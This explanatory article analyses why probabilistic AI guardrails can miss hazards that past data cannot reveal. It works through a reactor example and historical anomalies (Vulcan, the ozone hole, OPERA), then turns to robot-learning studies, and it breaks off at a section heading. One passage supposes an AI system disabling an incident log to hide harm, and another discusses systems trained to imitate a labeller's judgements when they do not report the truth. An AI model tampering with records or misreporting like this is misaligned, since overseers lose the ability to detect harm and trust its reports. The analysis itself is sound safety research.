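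*Tempering* makes it easier for a sampler to move between good hypotheses that are far apart. It raises every reward to a power between 0 and 1, which shrinks the ratios between rewards. If the path between two good hypotheses passes through one that is a million times less probable, raising the rewards to the power 1/4 reduces that factor to about 32. In *parallel tempering*, several chains of samples run at different powers and swap positions, so hypotheses found at lower powers can reach the chain that uses the original rewards. Xu tried this with 16 levels on the target with 32 basins, and it found the missing mass to four decimal places, using 15.7 times as much computation as the mode search. That target was continuous, but tempering needs no gradients, so it can also be used on discrete targets.

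Engineers can also test the sampler on hypotheses they already know. Holeczek and colleagues recommend a reference set of hypotheses that covers the full range of rewards. Developers then compare each hypothesis's reward with the sampler's probability of drawing it. If a hypothesis has a high reward but almost no chance of being drawn, the sampler has a gap.

Engineers can also test the sampler on simulated data, for which they know the correct hypothesis. In a *calibration test*, they draw a hypothesis from the prior, simulate data from it, run the sampler, and check whether the sampler's 90% regions contain the true hypothesis 90% of the time. Amortization makes it practical to repeat this on thousands of data sets. Dax and colleagues point out that errors on different data sets can cancel, and that a network that ignored the data and returned the prior would pass. The test also reveals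 little about rare dangers, because a hypothesis with a prior probability of one in a thousand generates only about one data set in a thousand.

Engineers should simulate many records from each dangerous hypothesis they can name and count how often the sampler finds that hypothesis. At the plant, they would simulate three-day records at 9 alerts a day. If the sampler found that rate in nearly every simulated record but not in the real record of 27 alerts, they would have reason to suspect the hypotheses rather than the search.

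## What if a missing hypothesis fits all past data and differs only on the proposed action?

A guardrail can approve a dangerous action even if its sampler works perfectly and every check passes. This can happen when a missing hypothesis predicts all the past data exactly as a listed hypothesis does, and differs from it only on the action the AI system now proposes.

Suppose the chemical plant has run its reactor for 1,000 days at temperatures between 60 and 79 degrees Celsius. Under the *steady* hypothesis, the vessel's pressure averages 50 bar at 70 degrees and rises by 0.2 bar per degree. The *runaway* hypothesis makes the same predictions up to 80 degrees but includes a second reaction that releases gas above that temperature. The AI system proposes heating the reactor to 95 degrees. At that temperature, the chance of a burst is 0.1% under the steady hypothesis and 60% under the runaway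 hypothesis.

If the guardrail includes only the steady hypothesis, it estimates the risk at 0.1%, below its 1% threshold, and approves the heating. Checks on the average, the highest reading and the dependence between days all pass, because the steady hypothesis describes the record correctly whichever hypothesis is true.

### Why no check on past data can separate them

Let $a$ and $b$ be two hypotheses that give the same probability to the data $D$. The equal likelihoods cancel in Bayes' theorem:

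$$\frac{P(a \mid D)}{P(b \mid D)}=\frac{P(a)\,P_a(D)}{P(b)\,P_b(D)}=\frac{P(a)}{P(b)}$$

The posterior odds therefore stay at the prior odds. If the guardrail included the runaway hypothesis with a prior of 1%, against 99% for the steady one, the runaway hypothesis would still have a posterior of 1% after a million days below 80 degrees. Murjani and Patel (2026) proved this for a class of processes in which each observation can depend on earlier actions and observations, and verified the proof with the proof checker Lean, in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*.

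A similar argument covers every check. Let $A(D)$ be the probability that a check raises an alarm on the record $D$ (a probability, because the check may use random simulations). If $a$ and $b$ give the same probability to every record the plant could have produced, then

$$\sum_D P_a(D)\,A(D)=\sum_D P_b(D)\,A(D)$$

An alarm is equally likely whichever hypothesis is true, because predictive checks, measures of surprise, sequential tests and sampler diagnostics all work from past data and the hypotheses the guardrail already holds. A check that raises a false alarm 1% of the time when the steady hypothesis is true will also raise an alarm 1% of the time when the runaway hypothesis is true.

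The same sum holds if $A(D)$ is the probability of approval. If a guardrail relies only on past data and approves the heating 99% of the time when it is safe, it must also approve the heating 99% of the time when it would probably burst the vessel.

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) proves the corresponding result for language-model agents that must decide whether to act or ask a question first. It also covers hypotheses that are only nearly equivalent, for which the probabilities of acting can differ by at most the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two hypotheses give to any event. If the second reaction released a trace of gas at 79 degrees, and the distance between the two hypotheses over the whole record were 3%, a check with a 1% false-alarm rate would have at most 4% power. A longer record would help in that case, because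 small daily differences add up.

*On Empirical Equivalence and Duality* (2020) discusses the philosopher W. V. Quine's definition of empirical equivalence, which requires two theories to agree on all possible observations, including future ones. The reactor hypotheses agree only on the plant's observations so far, so an observation above 80 degrees could separate them.

Varied data may not be enough to distinguish two hypotheses. In one of Murjani and Patel's examples, an agent visits every state of the model, but the posterior never changes because the two hypotheses differ only on an action the agent never takes. They also describe a freight planner who avoids a route for one period after each late delivery. The records include the route and late deliveries, but they can never show whether lateness persists into the next period. A single shipment sent just after a late delivery would test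 this. A guardrail that always refuses to heat the reactor above 80 degrees creates the same problem, because the record will never show whether refusing was necessary.

### Harm that occurred and harm that was recorded

Bengio and colleagues give an example in which two hypotheses differ in what counts as harm. Under one, the harm variable $H$ equals 1 when harm has occurred; under the other, it equals 1 when harm *is recorded* as having occurred. The two make identical predictions while the recording works, so their posterior odds stay at the prior odds.

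When the recording fails, the evidence favours the wrong hypothesis. Suppose the AI system disables the plant's incident log and then takes three actions, each with a 90% chance of causing harm, and the log shows no harm. The "occurred" hypothesis gives each blank entry a probability of 10%, and the "recorded" hypothesis gives it nearly 100%. After three entries, the odds have shifted by a factor of about 1,000 towards the "recorded" hypothesis, under which disabling the log prevents harm.

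A guardrail therefore has to act before the first failure. Bengio and colleagues show that with a small enough $\alpha$, both hypotheses will very probably stay in the credible set until then. If the "occurred" hypothesis also counts tampering with the log as harmful, the guardrail can refuse the first attempt, but only if its hypotheses include that one.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a related result about training AI systems to answer honestly. Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty, and makes no mistakes during training but would miss subtler faults later. A system that reports whether the code is correct fits these labels as well as one that predicts what the engineer would say. If the training method does not favor one system over another when both perform optimally in training, it may produce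 either. If the engineer does make mistakes during training, and the system can learn their pattern, the best-performing system always imitates the engineer.

### Equally accurate models that diverge on new data

The same problem occurs in trained models. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-back data of the same kind. Their simplest example is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate and the duration of the illness. Early in an outbreak, the case counts determine only the growth rate, which is the transmission rate minus 1/duration. A growth rate of 0.2 a day fits a transmission rate of 0.7 with an illness of two days, or 0.25 with an illness of 20 days. About 5% of the population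 is ill at the peak in the first case, and about 48% in the second. The model is correct in this example, so no test for misspecification should fail.

They also trained 50 image-recognition networks that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. Accuracy on ordinary test images was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points between networks. On heavily pixelated images the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and a network's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on pixelated ones.

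Later work found that the problem varies from task to task. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of data sets with realistic changes between training and use, reports a standard deviation between runs of 2.6% on changed data and 2.0% on familiar data, after excluding two data sets. The difference may be this small because each data set included training data from several sources, as well as changed data for choosing between models. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found that accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on changed data often rise together, with clear exceptions. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* that differently seeded runs of language models converge more reliably on frequent words than on rare ones.

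A November 2026 experiment by Yang and Park, reported in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, found much larger differences. They trained 278 small language models on statements about the positions of cities, again changing only the seed. Final training losses were within 5% of each other. They then taught each model a new task, using groups of cities that were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. On groups that mixed the two regions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. Only 15 models exceeded 30%, and just two of those were among the 27 with the lowest training loss.

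Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, prove that no learning method can avoid such errors by observation alone. If two hypotheses fit the data perfectly but disagree on a share $R$ of possible interventions, any method that learns only from observations will be wrong on at least $R/2$ of the interventions, on average, under one of them. This is because any answer on which the two disagree must be wrong under at least one. In their experiment, large handwritten digits were always reddish and small ones greenish. Networks trained on 60,000 images made no errors on held-back images, but were wrong on 26% of images in which the researchers had changed one digit, because they had learned to rely on colour. When one digit in ten had a random colour, the error fell to 3% as the training set grew.

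### Measuring how far an action lies from the data

The guardrail could refuse actions that are too unlike anything in the record. If past temperatures average 70 degrees with a standard deviation of 4, a proposed 95 degrees is more than six standard deviations above the average. This test needs no rival hypothesis, so it could stop the heating even if nobody had thought of a second reaction.

A distance-based check assumes that the distance measure includes the variable that matters, on a suitable scale. For example, disabling the incident log might change one software setting and leave temperature and pressure at their usual values. *A 6 or a 9?* (2025) adds that models trained to recognise unfamiliar inputs may not cover the whole range of the data, and that it can be hard to explain what made an input unfamiliar.

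The test also cannot distinguish harmless novelty from dangerous novelty. A plant with 20 valves, each open or closed, has more than a million possible settings, and a 1,000-day record covers less than 0.1% of them. If every new combination counts as distant, the guardrail will refuse nearly everything. *Norms at a Price* (2026) argues that this is normal for AI agents, because the number of possible action sequences grows so fast that an autonomous agent mostly operates outside its training data. It adds that detecting a change and deferring to someone else relies on developers being able to sample the conditions of use at least roughly during training.

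### Comparing hypotheses that fit equally well

Another test compares what different well-fitting hypotheses predict for the proposed action. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) compares models in this way on new, unlabeled inputs. A guardrail could likewise compare predictions for 95 degrees without heating anything.

Disagreement between models can be a useful signal. When D'Amour and colleagues compared 50 networks in pairs, the pairs disagreed on 25% of ordinary test images and 51% of photographs showing the same kinds of object in unusual settings.

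But the hypotheses may all agree and be wrong. Suppose the guardrail holds three curves that fit the reactor's record about equally well and predict 55, 56 and 58 bar at 95 degrees. If the vessel can burst only above 66 bar, all three put the risk below 1% and the guardrail approves the heating. Suppose it also holds a fourth hypothesis, that the cooling system fails above 85 degrees, which gives a 40% chance of a burst at 95. This hypothesis is wrong about the cause, but a guardrail that acts on the highest estimate will refuse the heating. So the guardrail can catch the danger without the true hypothesis if it holds another that also gives this action a high probability of harm. If every hypothesis it holds gives a low probability, comparing them cannot reveal the danger.

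Independent restarts are a poor way to find such a hypothesis. At the rate in Yang and Park's experiment, there is about a 57% chance that none of ten new runs would produce a model that generalised well. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) gave language models programming tasks with ambiguous descriptions. In one group of benchmarks, all ten programs written for a task behaved identically in 50% to 73% of cases, so comparing them did not reveal the ambiguity.

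A search directed at finding different models does better. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) trains several models so that each relies on different features of the data. *Finding Multiple Interpretations in Datasets* (2026) looked for accurate models with explanations as different as possible, and found three that relied on entirely different genes from those used in ten ordinary runs. But a search can find only hypotheses that the program can express.

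### Looking for a safe experiment

An action can distinguish between hypotheses that fit the same observations. *Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality* (2014) gives the example of two hypotheses, one that the weather controls a barometer and the other that the barometer controls the weather. Both fit the usual readings equally well, but someone can tell them apart by setting the barometer to "low" and then looking outside.

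Murjani and Patel's algorithm determines whether the current way of acting could ever distinguish between two fully specified hypotheses with finitely many states. If another way of acting would, the algorithm finds the shortest experiment that distinguishes them. Its results matched exhaustive checking on all 3,700 pairs they tried. For the reactor, however, the shortest experiment might be to heat the vessel above 80 degrees.

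Khanzadeh and colleagues set a budget for each experiment. Their method repeatedly chooses an intervention within the budget for which the remaining hypotheses predict different results, and discards those that predict wrongly. When no such intervention is left, it certifies that the remaining hypotheses all correctly predict the result of every intervention within the budget. In tests on image networks, this took an average of 13.6 interventions per image, and every certificate was correct when the true hypothesis was among the starting hypotheses.

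When the true hypothesis was missing, the certificate could be wrong without any warning. In some networks, an internal unit that was important under every hypothesis had no effect on the output. The method never tested this, because the hypotheses did not differ on it. With the larger cost limit, 97% of the runs that could manipulate the unit ended in an invalid certificate. Adding 20 random interventions exposed 69% of these errors. Khanzadeh and colleagues calculate that it takes $\ln(1/\beta)/\rho$ random tests to catch, with probability $1-\beta$, errors that affect a share $\rho$ of interventions. For a 1% share and 95% confidence, that is about 300 tests, and at the plant one of them might burst the vessel.

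The operators could instead heat a small sample of the mixture to 95 degrees in a laboratory. This assumes that the sample behaves like the full reactor, but a small sample loses heat faster, so it may not go into thermal runaway even if the reactor would. They could also raise the reactor's temperature in small steps, which assumes that the danger builds up gradually enough to give a warning.

### Does simplicity make such rivals improbable?

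One reply is that a sensible prior favours simple hypotheses, and "the same up to 80 degrees, then different" is more complicated than "the same throughout". If the second reaction takes ten extra bits to describe, and the prior halves with each bit, the runaway hypothesis is 1,024 times less probable than the steady one. In their newer paper, Bengio and colleagues use a similar argument against statements that acquire a hidden meaning in an AI system. Such a meaning takes longer to describe, so it must explain the data better to compensate.

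A guardrail needs some preference of this kind, because for almost any new action someone can construct a hypothesis that fits the past data and predicts disaster. Bengio and colleagues also require causal laws to stay the same over time, which excludes hypotheses such as "the same until tomorrow". This requirement does not exclude the runaway hypothesis, because a reaction that starts at 80 degrees can start on any day.

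Simplicity is a weaker guide to real thresholds. The volume of water follows a smooth curve between 20 and 90 degrees, and the simplest extrapolation wrongly continues that curve past the boiling point. The simpler hypothesis is also not always the safer one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. "Go to this place" is arguably a simpler rule than "find the coin". Similarly, Bengio and colleagues do not expect the "occurred" hypothesis to naturally outweigh the "recorded" one.

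The probabilities of many unlikely rival hypotheses can also add up. Suppose there are 100 versions of the runaway hypothesis, with different causes or starting temperatures, each 1,024 times less probable than the steady one. Together they hold about 9% of the probability. If each gives a 60% chance of a burst, the average estimate of harm is about 5%, so a guardrail that averages over the posterior would block the heating. The cautious rule with $\alpha$ at 1% would allow it, because none of the 100 is probable enough to enter the credible set.

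All these figures depend on the ten-bit penalty. If it is too large, no amount of data from below 80 degrees can correct it.

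## What did anomalies in the history of science turn out to mean?

When past data expose a misfit, someone still has to find the cause. Nineteenth-century astronomers saw Uranus and Mercury stray from the paths that Newton's law of gravitation predicted. In each case the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier blamed a planet nobody had identified, but he was right only about Uranus.

### Neptune and Vulcan

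Alexis Bouvard's tables of the motion of Uranus, published in 1821, soon disagreed with new observations, and Bouvard suspected an eighth planet. Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England calculated where a body would have to be for its gravity to explain the disagreement. On 23 September 1846, Johann Galle and Heinrich d'Arrest searched from Berlin and found Neptune. It was within 1 degree of Le Verrier's predicted position and 10 degrees of Adams's, according to *The advance of Mercury's perihelion* (2024). Earlier astronomers had seen Neptune many times without recognising it as a planet.

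The anomaly in Mercury's orbit concerned its perihelion, the point closest to the Sun, which slowly moves around the Sun. Astronomers measure this movement in arcseconds, each 1/3,600 of a degree. *The advance of Mercury's perihelion* gives later, more precise figures for the causes of the movement.

| Cause | Arcseconds per century |
|---|---|
| Slow turning of the Earth's axis, which shifts the reference point | 5,026 |
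| Gravity of the known planets | about 530 |
| Unexplained | about 43 |
| Total observed | 5,599 |

The unexplained part is less than 1% of the total, but the uncertainty is only about 0.5 arcseconds for the first row and 0.7 for Venus, the planet with the largest effect.

Le Verrier first considered observational error. *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (2017), a history of his work, recounts that he found discrepancies of several minutes and could not believe that observers as experienced as Cassini and Lalande had made errors that large. In 1859 he showed that adding 38 arcseconds per century to the advance of Mercury's perihelion removed the discrepancies almost completely. *Empirical Foundations of Relativistic Gravity* reports that Simon Newcomb raised the figure to 42.95 arcseconds in 1882.

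Le Verrier suggested that a planet inside Mercury's orbit could be the cause. A country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, then wrote to him that he had seen a small object cross the Sun on 26 March 1859. Le Verrier visited him, inspected his instruments, and on 2 January 1860 announced the discovery of the planet, which he called Vulcan. Other observers reported sightings over the following decades, and eclipse expeditions in 1901, 1905 and 1908 set out partly to look for it. No credible evidence of the planet emerged, according to *The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light* (2014).

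The reported planet was also far too small. *Vulcan and anomalous displacement of Mercury's perihelion* (2022) calculates that a body with the proposed mass, 1/17 of Mercury's, could not have caused the displacement. The planet would have needed 1.6 times Mercury's mass, and people might then have been able to see it since antiquity.

The American astronomer Asaph Hall changed the law of gravitation instead. Newton's force falls with the square of the distance, $1/r^2$. If the exponent is a number $n$ slightly above 2, the perihelion of a nearly circular orbit advances by an extra

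$$\Delta \approx 180^\circ\,(n-2) \quad\text{per orbit}$$

With $n$ = 2.00000016, this is 0.104 arcseconds per orbit. Mercury completes 415 orbits in a century, which gives 43 arcseconds.

Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity provided the accepted explanation in 1915, 56 years after Le Verrier's announcement of the anomaly. It predicts an extra advance, in radians per orbit, of

$$\Delta = \frac{6\pi GM}{c^2 a(1-e^2)}$$

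where $G$ is the gravitational constant, $M$ the Sun's mass, $c$ the speed of light, $a$ half the long axis of the orbit and $e$ a measure of how elongated the orbit is. For Mercury this also comes to 43 arcseconds per century. Hall had chosen his exponent to fit Mercury, but astronomers already knew every quantity in Einstein's formula. The two laws also disagree about other orbits. For the Earth, Hall's predicts an extra 10 arcseconds per century and Einstein's 3.8.

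### Where the blame can fall

The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that a physical theory makes predictions only in combination with other assumptions. For Mercury these included the list of planets, their masses and the accuracy of the telescopes. Let $T$ be the theory and $A_1,\dots,A_k$ the other assumptions. If together they imply an observation $O$, and $O$ does not occur, logic shows only that at least one of them is false:

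$$\neg O \;\Rightarrow\; \neg T \,\lor\, \neg A_1 \,\lor \dots \lor\, \neg A_k$$

The same difficulty arises for a guardrail, because each of its hypotheses combines claims about the chemical plant's reactor with claims about the plant's sensors. When every hypothesis fails a check, an engineer knows that each one contains a mistake, but not whether the mistake is about the reactor or the sensors.

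Bayes' theorem can divide the blame for an anomaly among possible causes, but the result depends heavily on the prior. Suppose an astronomer in 1900 considered an unseen planet ten times as probable as a fault in Newton's law, partly because of Neptune. Suppose also that each of the three eclipse expeditions would have had a 50% chance of finding Vulcan if it existed. Their failures would then reduce the odds from 10:1 to 1.25:1, still in the planet's favour. "A fault in Newton's law" was also a catch-all, like "none of the above", so nobody could use it to predict how far any perihelion should move until someone proposed a specific law.

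### The ozone hole over Antarctica

Ozone in the stratosphere, the layer of air above about 12 kilometres, absorbs harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would release chlorine there and destroy some of the ozone. Models predicted a small loss, which *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) puts at about 1% per decade, averaged over the globe.

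The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone at its Halley Bay station since the late 1950s. In May 1985, *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin, 1985) reported that the spring values had fallen considerably. In October 1983 they had dropped for the first time below 200 Dobson units, which is equivalent to a layer of pure ozone 2 millimetres thick at ground-level pressure. By 1984, the ozone layer over the station was about two thirds as thick as in earlier decades, according to UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*.

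Farman and colleagues criticised an assumption behind the forecasts. Scientists had calculated the expected losses for 30 degrees north, and others had often accepted them by default as global estimates.

### Did NASA's software delete the evidence?

NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite had been measuring ozone over Antarctica since 1978, so people asked why NASA had not announced the ozone loss first. The popular answer is that its software threw out the low readings. *The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, a teaching text from the Lawrence Hall of Science, says NASA scientists instructed the computer to ignore readings outside the expected range.

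The statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim had heard that NASA's software discarded low ozone readings over Antarctica because it used robust statistics, methods designed to limit the influence of outliers. Nobody he asked could supply any facts, so he wrote to NASA. *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Pukelsheim, 1990) printed the reply from Richard McPeters, who led the team that processed the data. McPeters wrote that the software flagged readings below 180 Dobson units as possible errors but never discarded any readings. The satellite made about 50 million measurements a year, some of which were bound to be faulty, and nobody had reported a reliable value that low before 1983. McPeters traced the myth to a television interview in which a colleague not directly involved in the processing had given a wrong answer.

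NASA's scientists give the following sequence of events:

1. In October 1983, the British scientist Jonathan Shanklin wrote to a NASA centre in Virginia about values near 200 units and asked whether satellites could confirm them. There is no record that the letter reached the satellite team in Maryland, which was processing data about nine months late.
2. In June or July 1984, that team processed the October 1983 data and saw a sudden rise in flagged readings. Bhartia and McPeters write that the team found the problem within hours.
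3. The team suspected the ageing instrument, ruled that out, and compared its readings with those of the only ground station whose data it had, at the South Pole. The station reported about 300 units, a normal value, when the satellite showed less than 180.
4. In October 1984, new data from the South Pole agreed with the satellite.
5. In December 1984, the team submitted a summary of its findings to a conference that would take place in Prague in August 1985. Farman's paper appeared in between.

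The South Pole figures for 1983 were wrong, because the operators had measured at the wrong wavelengths.

These recollections come from people defending their own work, and Farman remembered events differently. He said in an interview, which a reader quotes in a comment on Gavin Schmidt's *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017), that the software had flagged about 70% of the October data and nobody was looking. The conference summary is better evidence than anyone's memory, because the team submitted it five months before Farman's paper appeared. Schmidt, a climate scientist who had often repeated the popular story, concludes that the main problem was poor communication between groups, not excessive trust in an algorithm.

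Processing delays mattered on both sides. Maureen Christie's philosophical study *The Ozone Layer* (2001) has a chapter on the "crucial data backlog". The British had a pile of handwritten records from the decade when ozone began to fall.

The popular story is therefore wrong that the data were deleted, but the filter did reflect the expectations of the time. The software used 21 standard profiles of how ozone varies with height to convert measurements of reflected ultraviolet light into an amount of ozone. These profiles covered totals from 200 to 650 units, and the software could not reliably process totals far outside that range. The team had to extrapolate the profiles below 200 to map the hole. So the program tended to treat the readings that would have contradicted the accepted picture as errors.

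A guardrail can have the same problem if it cleans its data with rules based on its own hypotheses. If the plant's software treated any day with nine or more alerts as a sensor fault, three days with nine alerts each would leave no data, and the posterior would stay at the prior. A useful safeguard is to count the rejected readings and compare that number with what the hypotheses predict. At the real rate of 9 alerts a day, the software would reject 54% of days, whereas the hypothesis "3 a day" predicts 0.4%. NASA's team noticed the ozone hole through a similar rise in rejections.

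### What the chemical models left out

The modellers assumed that all the important reactions took place between gases. *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* (Solomon, 1999) explains why this made the predicted loss so small. Most of the chlorine from CFCs ends up in two compounds that do not attack ozone, hydrogen chloride (HCl) and chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂). With gas reactions alone, active chlorine is most abundant near 40 kilometres, where there is little ozone to destroy. The Antarctic loss occurred between about 12 and 25 kilometres, where most of the ozone is.

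In 1986 Susan Solomon and her co-workers proposed that the missing reactions happen on the surfaces of polar stratospheric clouds, which form in extreme cold:

$$\mathrm{HCl + ClONO_2 \;\rightarrow\; HNO_3 + Cl_2}$$

The two harmless compounds react to form nitric acid and chlorine gas. The nitric acid holds nitrogen that could otherwise turn the chlorine back into chlorine nitrate. When sunlight returns in spring, it splits the chlorine gas into atoms that attack ozone. In the main cycle, which other chemists identified in 1987, each chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone to form chlorine monoxide (ClO). Pairs of ClO molecules then combine, and sunlight releases their chlorine, which can attack ozone again.

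Two other serious explanations were that ozone-poor air was rising from below and that high solar activity had produced nitrogen oxides that destroyed ozone. Either could account for low totals, so further measurements of total ozone alone would not have settled the question. Measurements of other gases settled it by showing that the air over Antarctica was sinking in spring and that nitrogen oxides were unusually scarce. Near 20 kilometres, chlorine monoxide was about 100 times as abundant as the gas-only models predicted.

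Researchers had this evidence within a few years of Farman's paper, although governments had started planning to phase out CFCs before anyone knew about the ozone hole.

In 1978 John Noxon had reported an earlier anomaly, a steep drop in nitrogen dioxide towards the poles. Researchers listed this "cliff" among the unsolved problems of stratospheric chemistry, but they did not know that it had the same cause as the coming ozone loss. Solomon suggests that scientists could arguably have predicted the ozone hole if they had understood the cliff. People already knew about the clouds too, since the explorer Robert Falcon Scott had described one in his diary in 1911. But Solomon told MIT Technology Review that people did not think surface chemistry mattered in the stratosphere.

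Physicists had to replace a fundamental theory to explain Mercury's orbit, but the chemists' ozone models only lacked a process. A guardrail built from well-tested physical laws could also fail because it lacks a process.

### Neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

In September 2011 the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos, particles that pass easily through rock, had travelled faster than light. They had crossed about 730 kilometres of the Earth's crust, from the CERN laboratory near Geneva to a detector in central Italy. *Some light on "Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS beam"* (2011), an early response, repeats the figure of 7.4 kilometres per second for the apparent excess. Light would take about 2.4 milliseconds to cover that distance, so the neutrinos seemed to arrive 60 billionths of a second early.

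The discrepancy was about six times the stated uncertainty. If that uncertainty had been right, chance would have produced such an early arrival about once in a billion experiments. The main cause was a poorly connected optical fibre in the timing system. The final version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS beam* (2011), based on 15,223 neutrino interactions, reported an arrival time consistent with the speed of light. Antonello, Aprili and colleagues (2012), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector*, timed neutrinos from the same beam with a different detector and also found no excess over the speed of light. Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2012), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*, repeated OPERA's measurement with a dedicated beam and got the same result.

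A small p-value limits how plausible it is that chance caused the misfit, but it does not rule out a faulty instrument. A larger sample would not have helped OPERA, because the fault delayed the clock signal for every neutrino. The plant's nine alerts a day could have a similar cause. If a software fault records every alert three times, the true rate is 3 a day and raising the reactor's output is no more dangerous than the guardrail estimates. More days of the same log would make the misfit statistically stronger without showing that the reactor was in danger. (In this example, an engineer might notice that every daily count is a multiple of three.)

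Comparing an anomalous result with a second instrument's worked for OPERA, but it misled NASA in 1984, when a ground station's false reading contradicted the satellite's correct one. The false reading was persuasive partly because it matched what everyone expected.

### Why famous anomalies are a poor guide

In three of these four cases, the anomaly led to something new about the world. We can't infer from this how often alarms in general do so, because historians write about important discoveries such as Neptune and the ozone hole, while most faulty cables never become famous. OPERA's did only because the claim was so remarkable.

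The selection effect can be very large. Suppose 20 of 1,000 anomalies reveal something new and the other 980 are errors. If 90% of the discoveries become famous but only 1% of the errors do, 18 discoveries and about 10 errors will be famous. Nearly two thirds of the famous anomalies will then be real discoveries, compared with 2% of all anomalies. The true proportions are unknown, but Schmidt notes that when the number of anomalous satellite readings rises sharply, the first explanation is almost always a faulty sensor.

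Famous successes can also lead people to misread the next anomaly. After Neptune's discovery, the American astronomer Percival Lowell attributed small remaining discrepancies in the orbits of the outer planets to a "Planet X". Clyde Tombaugh's discovery of Pluto in 1930 seemed to confirm the idea. But the discovery of Pluto's moon Charon in 1978 allowed astronomers to estimate Pluto's mass, which was far too small to cause the discrepancies. Astronomers later found that the discrepancies largely disappeared when they used a more accurate mass for Neptune.

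## Have machines been made to act more cautiously when nothing they know fits?

Astronomers could spend decades looking for the cause of an anomaly, but a robot working next to a person may have to respond within seconds, before anyone knows the cause. Researchers have built robots that learn less from a person, keep further away or switch to a safer action when observations fit none of their hypotheses. This reduced harm or error in some experiments, but the researchers had nearly always chosen which factor the hypotheses left out.

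### Learning less from a person the robot cannot understand

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, worked with a seven-joint robot arm that infers what a person wants when they guide it through a whole task or push it while it moves. Each hypothesis is a possible aim $\theta$, a set of weights on features such as the distance between a cup and the table. If the person cares about something outside these features, ordinary Bayesian inference settles on the available aim that fits least badly.

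To avoid this, the robot also infers a *situational confidence* $\beta$, which measures how well an aim explains the person's behaviour:

$$P(\xi \mid \theta,\beta)=\frac{e^{-\beta C_\theta(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'} e^{-\beta C_\theta(\xi')}}$$

Here $\xi$ is the observed movement, $C_\theta(\xi)$ is its cost under aim $\theta$, and the sum covers the alternative movements. If $\beta$ is large, people nearly always choose the lowest-cost movement. If $\beta$ is zero, every movement is equally probable whatever the aim, so the posterior over aims stays equal to the prior. A low $\beta$ therefore works like a "none of the above" entry with a definite likelihood.

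Bobu and colleagues tested 19 aims and nine values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 100. Twelve people moved a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's features were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When people were told to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the right aim. When they were told to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, confidence was low for every aim.

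Two other set-ups went wrong. In one, which used a different starting position, some people who were protecting their clothes also happened to avoid the laptop, and the robot became confident that the laptop was what they cared about. In the other, people had to keep the cup close to the table, which was one of the aims the robot considered. They lowered the cup gradually, but the robot's formula favoured lowering it at once, so a single demonstration could leave the robot unsure of the aim. The robot did identify it from all 12 demonstrations together.

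For pushes, the robot needs an estimate in real time. It compares the actual push $u$ with $u^*$, the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\lambda\,(\lVert u\rVert^2-\lVert u^*\rVert^2)}$$

where $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push and $\lambda$ is the weight the model gives to effort. If someone turns the cup upright and this happens to lower it slightly, most of the effort looks wasted to a robot that only knows about height, so $\hat\beta$ is low. The robot converts $\hat\beta$ into a probability that it can explain the push, and scales down what it learns accordingly. The conversion uses earlier pushes that the researchers had labelled as explainable or not.

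In a user study, 12 people corrected either the cup's height or its angle, and the robot had the relevant feature in half the tasks. When the feature was missing, the new method ended significantly closer to the desired movement than one that learned fully from every push (p = 0.001), but the two methods did not differ significantly when the feature was present. Participants reported fewer unwanted changes with the new method but did not rate the robot significantly better at completing the task.

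That last result is unsurprising, because a robot that learns less does not necessarily act more cautiously. If it ignores a push it cannot explain, it carries on with the movement the person was trying to change. A guardrail that ignored puzzling data would likewise go on approving whatever it approved before. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot could instead stop and ask when $\beta$ is low for every aim, but the user study did not test this. Their earlier conference paper, *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), says the robot should ideally also identify the missing feature.

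The researchers consider the biggest limitation to be that a rich set of hypotheses may contain some aim that explains almost any single input fairly well, so the robot mistakes misspecification for slight noise. Only many varied inputs can then reveal the problem. The method also cannot tell whether the error lies in the list of aims or in the formula for how people choose movements. In the demonstrations near the table, the error was in the formula, because people had the right aim but pursued it differently than the formula assumed.

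### Keeping further away from an unpredictable walker

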